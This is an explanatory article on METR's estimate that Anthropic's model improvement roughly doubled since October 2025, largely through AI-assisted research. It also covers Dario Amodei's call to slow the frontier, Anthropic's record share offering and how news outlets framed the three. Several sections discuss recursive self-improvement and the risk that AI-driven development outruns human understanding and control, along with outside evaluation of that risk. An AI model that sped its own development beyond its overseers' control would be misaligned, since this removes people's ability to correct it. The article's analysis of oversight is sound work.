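# Anthropic's faster AI development, Dario Amodei's calls to slow down, and the company's share offering

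## The companies, the people and the order of events

Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, develops Claude, a family of AI models that hold conversations, write software and carry out long assignments with little supervision. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the AI industry to slow down. Nearly eight weeks later an outside evaluator, METR, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely with the help of AI. Two weeks after that, Anthropic sold shares to the public in the largest such sale on record. Journalists soon contrasted these events.

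### Anthropic and Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 with a group of AI researchers that included his sister Daniela, now the company's president. Anthropic began selling Claude in early 2023. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic (ANT) Stock Price, News & Analysis*, customers use it through Anthropic's own apps, through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and inside other companies' business software. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, from $1.16 billion a year earlier.

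Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the business, can generally appoint and dismiss most of the directors. On paper, this structure gives Anthropic's board more freedom than most to give up some profit for safety. It is harder to say how much the board would use that freedom under pressure from the stock market.

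Amodei sets out his views in long essays on his website. The most relevant one here, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared on 12 September 2026. "Pacing" is his word for slowing, but not halting, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

### METR

METR (pronounced "meter", short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It studies the most advanced AI agents, which are AI systems that act on a computer as well as answer questions, and tries to establish whether the companies building them are on course to lose control of them. *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* (Babiloni, 2026), a profile for the Spanish technology site Xataka, traces METR to a team inside the Alignment Research Center, the organisation of the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, led the team and still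 runs METR, which became independent in 2023.

METR is probably best known for measuring the length of the tasks, in hours of human work, that AI agents can complete. It also developed an early version of the idea that developers should strengthen their safeguards as their models reach measured levels of ability. Many developers have since adopted similar policies, including Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards and reports to how capable its models are.

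Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. METR says it has received support from The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations such as The Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute, as well as a small income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept large numbers of free tokens from the companies. Developers measure and bill the use of their models in these units of text, so METR gets free use of the models it studies.

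Babiloni reported doubts about METR's independence, and METR's founder did come from the same laboratories that it now examines. A more direct conflict arose during the work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts METR's disclosure that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could lead to it losing access later. These are real reasons for caution, but it isn't obvious which answer a biased evaluator would have favoured, because fast improvement worries regulators and pleases investors, and Anthropic was dealing with both in the autumn of 2026.

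The work led to two METR publications. The main one was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). R&D stands for research and development, and acceleration means the present rate of model improvement divided by an earlier rate. The companion was *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic periodically assesses the dangers of its models in a Risk Report, which it writes in a public version and a fuller private one.

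Outside evidence of this kind is rare. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in their Associated Press (AP) story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks has come from the AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves on safety.

### Recursive self-improvement

Amodei's essay and METR's study both respond to worries about recursive self-improvement, which Amodei defined as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI".

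To make a better model, people think of changes worth trying, write the code, run experiments on a large number of chips and judge the results. If a model can take over part of that work, its successor arrives sooner or turns out better than it otherwise would have. The successor can then take over more of the work, so the next model arrives sooner still. Development may not accelerate in this way, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and inputs such as chips and data may run short no matter how capable the models become. METR looked for such shortages at Anthropic and found none that was holding back progress.

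Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports how much code a typical engineer adds to the company's software each day. The amount stayed level from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and rose more steeply in 2026 when the models could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level, with Claude writing much of the code and the engineer directing and reviewing. Anthropic added that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

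People use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for different situations. Amodei applied it to the growing share of AI research that AI was already doing. Others keep it for a loop that runs with little or no human work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used this second meaning when he wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation put "full RSI" less than a year away. In October 2026, Anthropic had the first but not the second. METR's understanding was that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that it might soon.

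### Public offerings and the S-1

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. It brings in money, and afterwards anyone can buy or sell the shares on a stock exchange. In the United States the company must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. The S-1 contains the company's accounts, a description of its business and a list of "risk factors" that could harm it. US securities law makes a company liable for misleading statements in this document. Anthropic therefore faces legal liability if what it wrote there about speed and safety is misleading, and an essay by its chief executive does not expose it in the same way.

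A company may first submit a draft S-1 to the SEC for confidential review. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that the company must then make the S-1 public at least 15 days before its roadshow, the round of meetings at which it and its bankers pitch the shares to investors. An amended version, the S-1/A, often adds the expected price range. According to IPO Monitor, a site that tracks offerings, final pricing comes one to three weeks after the roadshow begins. Anthropic launched its roadshow 15 days after its S-1 became public, the earliest day the rule allowed.

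### Timeline

- 1 June 2026: Anthropic (2026) announces that it has submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC in confidence. The company says that this gives it the option of going public and that the decision will depend on market conditions, among other things.
- 12 August: METR staff begin work at Anthropic. Over the next eleven weeks the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people hold some fifteen interviews with employees and study internal data.
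- 12 September: Amodei publishes the essay in which he urges AI developers to slow the improvement of their models. He also proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside AI companies, and names METR as a suitable one.
- 26 October: Anthropic (2026) announces the public filing of its S-1 and its plan to list on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol ANT. The company has not yet settled the number of shares or the price range.
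- 29 October: METR's work at Anthropic ends.
- 2 November: Anthropic files an amended S-1, which still leaves the number of shares and the price range blank.
- 5 November: METR publishes its assessment and the companion review. AP reports the finding the same day and connects it with Amodei's call and the coming share sale.
- 9 November: Xataka reports on the finding.
- 10 November: Anthropic files Amendment No. 2 to the S-1, offering 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, and launches its roadshow.
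- 19 November: Anthropic's shares begin trading on Nasdaq.
- 30 November: Amodei publishes a second essay.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Told Bankers IPO Pricing Figures Were Inaccurate, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays a Reuters story that a copy of the 2 November filing sent to bankers listed about 867 million shares at $70 to $80, and that Anthropic then told them these figures were inaccurate. The price range of 10 November was still close to them.

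Anthropic was preparing to sell shares more than three months before Amodei called for a slowdown in his essay, so the sale was not a change of mind after the essay. METR had already been working inside the company for a month when he proposed that evaluators should work inside AI companies. The faster improvement that METR measured began around October 2025, so most of it came before the essay, and Amodei was already leading a company moving at roughly that speed when he made his appeal. METR's work ended less than seven weeks after the essay, so its estimate alone can't show that Anthropic ignored its chief executive's advice.

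### The listing in early December 2026

The offering went ahead later in November, as AP had expected. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the top of the range it had given on 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) gives an opening price of $111.50 on 19 November, the first day of trading, and a close of $97.17, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), passing the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June. At $83 a share, that is roughly 980 million shares, which suggests that Anthropic increased the number of shares as well as the price after 10 November.

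In the 10 November version of the filing, Anthropic was selling about 97% of the shares and existing stockholders the rest, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). Most of the money therefore went to the company to fund its business, and only a small part went to early owners who sold shares.

Estimates of the whole company's value vary widely, though any of them would place Anthropic among the most valuable companies in the world. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) reported that even the top of the range was well below the $2 trillion some had floated a few weeks earlier. Bot Mutiny multiplied the share counts in the filing by the proposed prices and got between $916 billion and $1.24 trillion. The higher figure includes employees' stock options and shares still to vest. On the first day of trading,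 *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) put the value at $1.5 trillion.

In early December the shares were trading above the offer price. On 2 December, Moadel (2026) reported a one-week gain in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, but warned that the price could come under pressure when the lock-ups expire. These agreements stop insiders from selling for a time after an offering.

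### The question that the coverage raised

Reporters had begun to notice a tension before METR published its estimate of the speed of Anthropic's AI development. On the day the S-1 became public, CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"* (2026) described the company as "barreling ahead" with its offering despite growing concern about AI going rogue. A company can want all its rivals to slow down together and still think it pointless, or even harmful, to slow down alone. But asking everyone to slow down while speeding up looks inconsistent, and raising $81 billion at the same time makes it look worse.

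## What METR measured at Anthropic

Any charge that Anthropic sped up while its chief executive called for a slowdown depends on how much it sped up, and METR's assessment is the best public evidence on that. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving compared with the past, and how much of the change came from AI. Its published case for the first estimate relies mainly on benchmark scores, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR relied on most. Its estimate of AI's share of the acceleration is closer to an informed guess.

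### The evidence METR had

METR researchers Tom Cunningham, Nate Rush, Parker Whitfill and Hjalmar Wijk wrote the assessment, according to Globaia, a site that charts AI progress. Their interviews with employees would be weak evidence alone, because people find it hard to judge how much faster a tool makes them. Anthropic also supplied internal data on the computing power it used for training, its number of employees, their use of AI, and its models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

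In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR called this access "unprecedented" and said it also covered analyses of the speed-up from AI and forecasts for a future model. METR also listed metrics on pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and on reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. METR's assessment therefore can't show whether the company was also using its extra speed for safety work. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR disclosed that the company had removed a majority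 of the evidence METR found most informative.

### How a rate comes out of benchmark scores

A single benchmark measures several years of progress poorly because it distinguishes between models for only part of that time. Early models fail nearly all of it, and later models pass nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's version, AECI, combines internal and outside tests. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* traces AECI to Anthropic's evaluations for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The underlying method is item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who took different tests.

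In its common form, the method assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. The models don't all have to take the same tests, so long as the tests overlap enough to link them.

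The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. A score twice as high therefore doesn't mean a model is twice as capable. Rates can still be compared, so if models start gaining twice as many points a year, the pace of improvement has doubled.

METR fitted the scores of Anthropic's models against time and compared the slopes before and after October 2025. Globaia puts the earlier slope at about 15 points a year and the later one at about 29. The ratio of the two gives METR's central estimate that scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

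Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimate from the roughly 1.7x that Anthropic had published with its Haiku model to METR's 1.9x. Mowshowitz thinks these models also rule out the possibility that Anthropic made one jump and then returned to its earlier pace, because their scores keep climbing faster than the previous trend. The released models alone could suggest such a jump. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the previous trend line, which rises by 13.6 points a year, putting it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, was only about one point above the same line.

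### From 1.9x to "around twice"

The interval of 1.5x to 2.8x covers the scatter of the scores around the fitted lines, but not the choices an analyst makes before fitting them, such as which benchmarks to include. When METR varied such choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1x, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9x.

The shape of the trend is another such choice. In a separate study of whether AI progress had accelerated, Epoch AI compared a straight line with a line that bends once, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves, including an exponential. A line that bends once has one rate before the bend and another after it, so the ratio between them is simple to calculate. The rate on a curve changes continuously, so the ratio depends on the dates compared.

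METR also ran the calculation with models from all developers, and the acceleration fell to 1.4x. It offered two explanations. The first is that Anthropic's position in 2025 made its later progress look too fast. Bot Mutiny describes this as a possible understatement of Anthropic's earlier figures, while Globaia describes it as Anthropic having trailed the leading models at the time. On either reading, Anthropic's recent trend starts too low and some of the rise is catching up, so 1.4x is more accurate. The second is that rival companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. That would have inflated their old scores and made the industry's progress since then look too slow, so 1.4x would be too low for Anthropic.

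It is hard to choose between these explanations from public data, but Epoch AI's index provides a rough check that doesn't depend on Anthropic's records. Epoch scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 154 in November 2025, and Globaia's chart of the same index puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 a year later, a rise of about 20 points. The average rise from GPT-4 in March 2023, at 122, to Gemini 3 Pro was about 12 points a year. These figures are approximate because Epoch refits the index as it adds models, which can move old scores by a few points. But they suggest that the best models across the industry have been improving faster than their longer-run average.

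The comparison also depends on the baseline. METR noted that the true acceleration could be lower than its estimate if the historical rate was unusually slow. For the industry as a whole, the baseline looks fast, if anything. Epoch found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were emerging and the leading companies were turning to reinforcement learning. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so almost all of it falls after that acceleration. Anthropic alone could still have had a slow 2024 or 2025, a possibility raised by the 1.4x figure.

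METR judged overall that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal and results that a computer can grade, at around twice the rate of the baseline period. It would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. The people who made this judgement had seen the redacted evidence, so it rests only partly on the 1.9x figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the view to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. The Associated Press version in Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), describes Anthropic as developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which is close but leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks and the nineteen-month baseline.

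Even at the low end of METR's range, Anthropic is developing AI about a third faster than before. That still contrasts with Amodei's calls to slow down, though less sharply than a doubling would.

### Computing power, hiring and the 80% guess

METR had Anthropic's internal figures on the computing power used to train models, and said it was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Computing power was the obvious alternative to AI as an explanation, because AI companies train each generation of models with far more of it than the last, and this alone makes the models better. But steady growth in computing power was already part of the earlier trend, so it could explain an acceleration only if that growth had sped up too.

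METR also reviewed headcount data. A company that suddenly hired researchers much faster might well improve its models faster. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the human workforce has been growing at about the same rate as before. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted text, so this is not a finding of the assessment. If Cotra is right, extra staff explain little of the change.

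With training compute and hiring ruled out, factors other than AI may still have contributed to the acceleration, such as researchers finding better methods. METR thought non-AI factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Reinforcement learning is one plausible factor. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) gives it as an example of progress simply becoming easier to make. METR's guess that "perhaps" 80% of the acceleration was due to AI applies to October 2026, not the whole preceding year.

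Anthropic's own figures on automation fit this order of events. The company divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did. According to Globaia, Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August, where "led" means that it did most of a task from a high-level request and a person approved the result. Because Claude led so little of the work in March, it is unlikely to have caused most of an acceleration that started the previous October, though it could have helped in smaller ways. By August it could have contributed much more.

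For example, if the old rate of model improvement is 1 and the present rate is 2, the extra speed is 1. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it contributes 0.8 and everything else contributes 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would still be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate.

This assumes that the contributions add. They may multiply instead, for instance if a better training method also makes each AI-assisted experiment more useful. In that case, an 80–20 split of a doubling gives about 1.74x (2^0.8) from AI and about 1.15x (2^0.2) from the rest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's numbers as a 1.7x acceleration from AI alone, whereas adding would give 1.8x. The table applies the 80% guess across METR's range.

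| Overall acceleration | Pace without AI if contributions add | Pace without AI if they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.06x | 1.05x |
| 2x | 1.2x | 1.15x |
| 3x | 1.4x | 1.25x |

The choice between adding and multiplying clearly matters less than the uncertainty about the overall figure and about the 80% itself.

The 80% figure is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Cotra says that METR's reasons for it are redacted, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role. METR called the judgement substantially uncertain.

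Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes what is probably the most interesting objection. Researchers use computing power to test ideas as well as to train the final model. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, since ideas that nobody can test are worth little. Tadepalli uses a model in which

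software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once one allows for this. It is easy to see how that could happen. If effective labour and research compute both double, progress doubles as well. Doubling labour alone gives 2^0.55, or about 1.46x, which is a little under half of the extra speed.

Tadepalli infers the size of the scale-up from what Anthropic had reason to do. How much the scale-up weakens METR's guess also depends on what counts as acceleration caused by AI. If the company bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could argue that AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. The distinction between AI tools and computing power matters more for policy. If computing power caused part of the acceleration, a limit on research compute would slow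 Anthropic down even if its AI tools kept improving.

### What a doubling implies for the researchers

Doubling the pace of model progress requires a much larger speed-up in the work of the people building the models. Cotra reasons that progress comes from training compute and better algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. For example, if each source used to supply half of the progress, doubling the total from 1 to 2 while compute still supplies 0.5 means that algorithms must supply 1.5, three times as much as before.

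Better algorithms in turn need both labour and experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. To allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution, Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x for the speed-up in algorithms, which requires 4x to 9x as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra's final estimate for labour is about 10x today, though this is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x.

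That agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In a review published in May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey about model use, partly because METR's earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. A controlled experiment would be better evidence, and METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of one. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) a model, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. The pilot compared two models on one task, so it can't confirm a total speed-up of 10x over working without AI, but it does show that a newer model can make a large difference to a real piece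 of AI engineering.

### Well-specified tasks and messier work

All of METR's acceleration figures concern well-specified tasks. Most benchmarks consist of such tasks, and reinforcement learning works best on them because a computer can check and reward the answer immediately. AI may be improving more slowly at work with no clear measure of success, such as choosing a research direction. METR said the link between its benchmark figures and broader real-world ability was uncertain.

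Later work by METR gives some reason to take this limit seriously. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports new tests of publicly available models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the same update, METR also found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

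These results are compatible with the assessment because they concern how good the models are now, while the assessment concerned how fast they are improving. Models could be poor judges of research and still be getting better quickly. But if their judgement isn't improving, Anthropic's research may depend more and more on people for it.

METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on a growing number of the benchmarks. In the formula above, the expected score hardly rises once capability is far above difficulty, so a small error in the score causes a large error in the estimated capability. The few tests that remain hard then determine most of the result.

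### No bottleneck in sight

METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, and it called the risk of even faster acceleration significant. Globaia notes that METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and that METR thought it might be missing some.

Some economists have argued that extra research labour would achieve little without matching growth in computing power for experiments. Davidson concludes that the strong version of this view is wrong if AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress. A shortage of computing power could still begin to limit progress a bit later, which Davidson considers the more plausible version anyway. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, in which case progress would slow if the runs stopped growing, though Davidson counts METR's finding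 on bottlenecks as evidence against this.

Even with no visible obstacle, the doubled pace may not keep rising. Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman, whose analysis Globaia summarises, point out that METR's data fit a one-time increase as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. If the present pace holds, 2027 will bring roughly two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If there is a loop, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years' worth. METR measured the average pace since October 2025, which can't distinguish between the two.

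### How independent METR was

Anthropic offered METR access, so METR worked inside the company, unpaid. It used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse data. METR lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the other companies that have given it access and tokens, which it uses in its evaluations, research and engineering. But Amodei's endorsement of METR as an embedded evaluator was awkward because it came in the middle of the assessment.

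METR's record suggests this has not made it deferential. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It objected to the staff survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. In the companion review of November, METR again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

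Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they were looking for a dramatic number.

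## How news outlets put the finding, the calls and the share sale together

AP published its story on 5 November, the day METR released the assessment, and news sites from Salt Lake City to Hyderabad reprinted it. The story reported METR's finding alongside Amodei's calls and the coming share sale, but didn't explain how they were connected. The short summaries published with it were blunter about the connection. Two Spanish sites based their headlines on the contrast, while several specialist writers didn't mention it. Anthropic had written about acceleration in its amended S-1 on 2 November, but outlets mostly covered that filing in separate stories.

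### The Associated Press story

Chan and Huamani wrote in their first sentence that Anthropic's AI development was about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier, "amid the CEO's calls to slow down" the improvement of the technology. The sentence attributes all of this to METR's analysis. But according to AP, METR had focused on whether the growth of Anthropic's internal capabilities had accelerated and how much of that was due to AI, not on whether Amodei was consistent. It is reasonable for reporters to compare the finding with his calls themselves, but a hurried reader could think that an independent evaluator had caught the company contradicting itself.

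AP mentioned the share sale twice. It wrote that Anthropic had invited METR to review its data and interview its staff "as it prepares for its Wall Street debut", and later that the listing could be the biggest ever. The word "as" refers to timing, and nothing in the story suggests that Anthropic brought METR in to impress investors or sped up its AI development to sell shares.

AP also pointed out that Amodei made his September appeal while METR was conducting its assessment. This is accurate, but the assessment covered progress since October 2025, a much longer period than METR spent conducting it. Someone who confuses the two periods might think that Anthropic doubled its speed around the time of the essay.

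Later in the story, AP quoted Amodei's warning about recursive self-improvement: "Left unchecked, it could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". It also reported METR's concern that using AI to improve AI could compound the acceleration. Together, these passages allow a kinder reading, in which the finding looks like evidence for the danger Amodei had described. AP used the same finding in its headline and first sentence to raise a doubt about Amodei, although a company can be right about a danger and still add to it.

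AP included many of METR's caveats and said the report was "peppered" with them. The acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks and not to "messy" ones. Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look bigger. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates, and METR's team had some disagreements. However, AP first mentioned the restriction to well-specified tasks in the seventh paragraph, well after the unqualified claim about "artificial intelligence systems".

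AP did not report that METR would have been unsurprised by 1.3x or 3x, and it gave METR's guess of 80% for AI's share as "much of the reason". Instead of a range, it used a comparison from METR's report, that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before that. This is easier to picture than a ratio of two slopes, and probably the better choice for a general audience, but it makes the doubling sound more settled than it was. AP was also a bit firmer than METR on what might hold progress back. It wrote that the researchers had found no bottlenecks, while METR had seen no clear one over the next twelve months.

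### From "amid" to "despite"

AP's headline described Anthropic as accelerating "amid slowdown calls", which means only that the two things happened at the same time. The summary attached to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) went further, reporting that Anthropic's development had doubled in speed within a year "despite CEO Dario Amodei's calls to slow down model capabilities". "Despite" suggests that the calls should have restrained the company but didn't. That fits poorly with the dates, because most of the acceleration came before the essay.

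The summary also made two smaller changes. It dropped "around", which turned METR's rough judgement into an exact doubling, and it described Amodei as asking to slow down "model capabilities", when he had asked to slow their improvement. Search engines and social networks often display such summaries under a headline, so many people may have seen this version without opening the story.

The sharper word probably came from AP, not from local editors. The same sentence appears, word for word, in the summary of *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the copy on KSL, a Salt Lake City news site, and two newsrooms are unlikely to have written it independently. The ABC News page also dates from 1:21 p.m. New York time, about an hour before the time stamp on an early full text of the AP story, so the milder and stronger versions went out together,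 and the wording didn't get stronger as the story passed from site to site.

KSL also printed a list of key takeaways, the first of which changed the story. It reported that the "group said" Anthropic was "accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year, despite CEO's slowdown call". KSL wrongly credited METR with the contrast and confused speed with acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate. Accelerating twice as fast would mean that the rate was rising twice as quickly as before, a much more alarming claim that METR did not make.

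Other copies of the story softened the contrast or shifted the emphasis. Scripps News added "reportedly" to the headline, and its summary mentioned the doubling and its source but not Amodei. The ABC station in San Diego ran this version, so two sites under the ABC name carried different summaries of the same story on the same day. India's Deccan Chronicle kept "amid" in the headline. Beneath it, the paper repeated Chan and Huamani's point that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks has come from AI companies. On that framing, the main news is that an outsider had been able to look, and Amodei's consistency is a side issue.

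### Anthropic's reply

AP first reported that Anthropic did not immediately comment. Later that afternoon, it replaced this line in its story with a response from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who had written a long post about the assessment on X. McCandlish is also the company's responsible scaling officer, in charge of applying its Responsible Scaling Policy.

McCandlish did not dispute the finding. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." METR had similarly written that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were quite unsure what to make of it.

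McCandlish conceded that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. KSL's updated copy reports his defense that an account of exactly what was driving the speed-up would be "commercially sensitive" and "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". The description METR had published includes only the second reason, with Anthropic calling the redactions "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish was therefore more candid than the company's official wording. Both reasons would justify much the same redactions, because a rival who learned Anthropic's methods could both speed up the race and take its customers, so an outsider can't tell which reason weighed more.

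McCandlish also distinguished METR's study from the work of the embedded evaluators that Anthropic was welcoming as part of its "commitment to pacing the frontier", but thought the study showed why such evaluators are a good idea. AP's early text had ended with Amodei's support for embedded evaluators and his mention of METR as a suitable one, so readers could easily have mistaken the study for the first result of that commitment.

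He argued that the speed of AI progress matters for safety because it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. If so, Anthropic's doubled pace is itself a safety problem. In these remarks he accepted the measurement and defended the secrecy around it, but he didn't explain why Anthropic should have carried on at that pace after its chief executive had asked the industry to slow down, the question AP's headline raised.

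### Two Spanish headlines

In its 9 November headline, the Spanish technology site Xataka contrasted Anthropic's request to slow AI development with the claim that the company's AI is advancing twice as fast as last year. *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* (Alcolea, 2026) opens with what Alcolea calls a curious message from Amodei in mid-September. He recalls Xataka's suggestion at the time that the message was perhaps less a call for responsibility than a way to ease finances that might stop adding up. He then writes that time puts everything in its place and turns to METR's finding.

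The transition makes it seem as if METR had confirmed Xataka's earlier suspicion. METR's figure concerns how fast the models improved, so it can't show what Amodei hoped to gain from a slowdown. If anything, one would expect a company that wanted to reduce its costs to slow down, though Alcolea might answer that Anthropic could risk that only if its rivals did too.

The body of the article is more careful than its opening, and in some ways more informative than AP's. It gives readers most of what they need to question the headline. Alcolea gives the dates of METR's work and notes that it began before Amodei's appeal. He states the restriction to well-defined tasks, the baseline period, the range around the estimate and the guess about AI's share, which he describes as subjective. He also reports that the researchers had not reached a consensus on the causes.

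One of the article's subheadings is less reliable. It lists hiring before AI among the causes of the acceleration, although METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

The news site Qué! published its version the same day. The headline of *Anthropic pide frenar la IA justo cuando sus modelos IA avanzan* (2026) describes Anthropic as asking for a slowdown "justo cuando" ("just when") its models are advancing at double the pace. This is true in that the models were already improving at roughly that rate when Amodei wrote the essay. But the headline uses the present tense eight weeks after the essay, which makes the appeal and the finding look like events of the same week.

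The summary below the headline in Qué! gives the figure of 1.9 and says the company "censuró", or censored, the most revealing evidence. METR's word was "redacted", and its terms of access allowed this. There is some basis for "censored", since the company removed most of the best evidence from a report about itself, but the word leaves out the reason Anthropic gave and the fact that METR was free to disclose the redactions. Qué! also presents 1.9 as the amount by which AI speeds up its own development at Anthropic, but the figure is METR's estimate of the whole acceleration in benchmark scores, whatever the cause.

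### Stories that reported only the measurement

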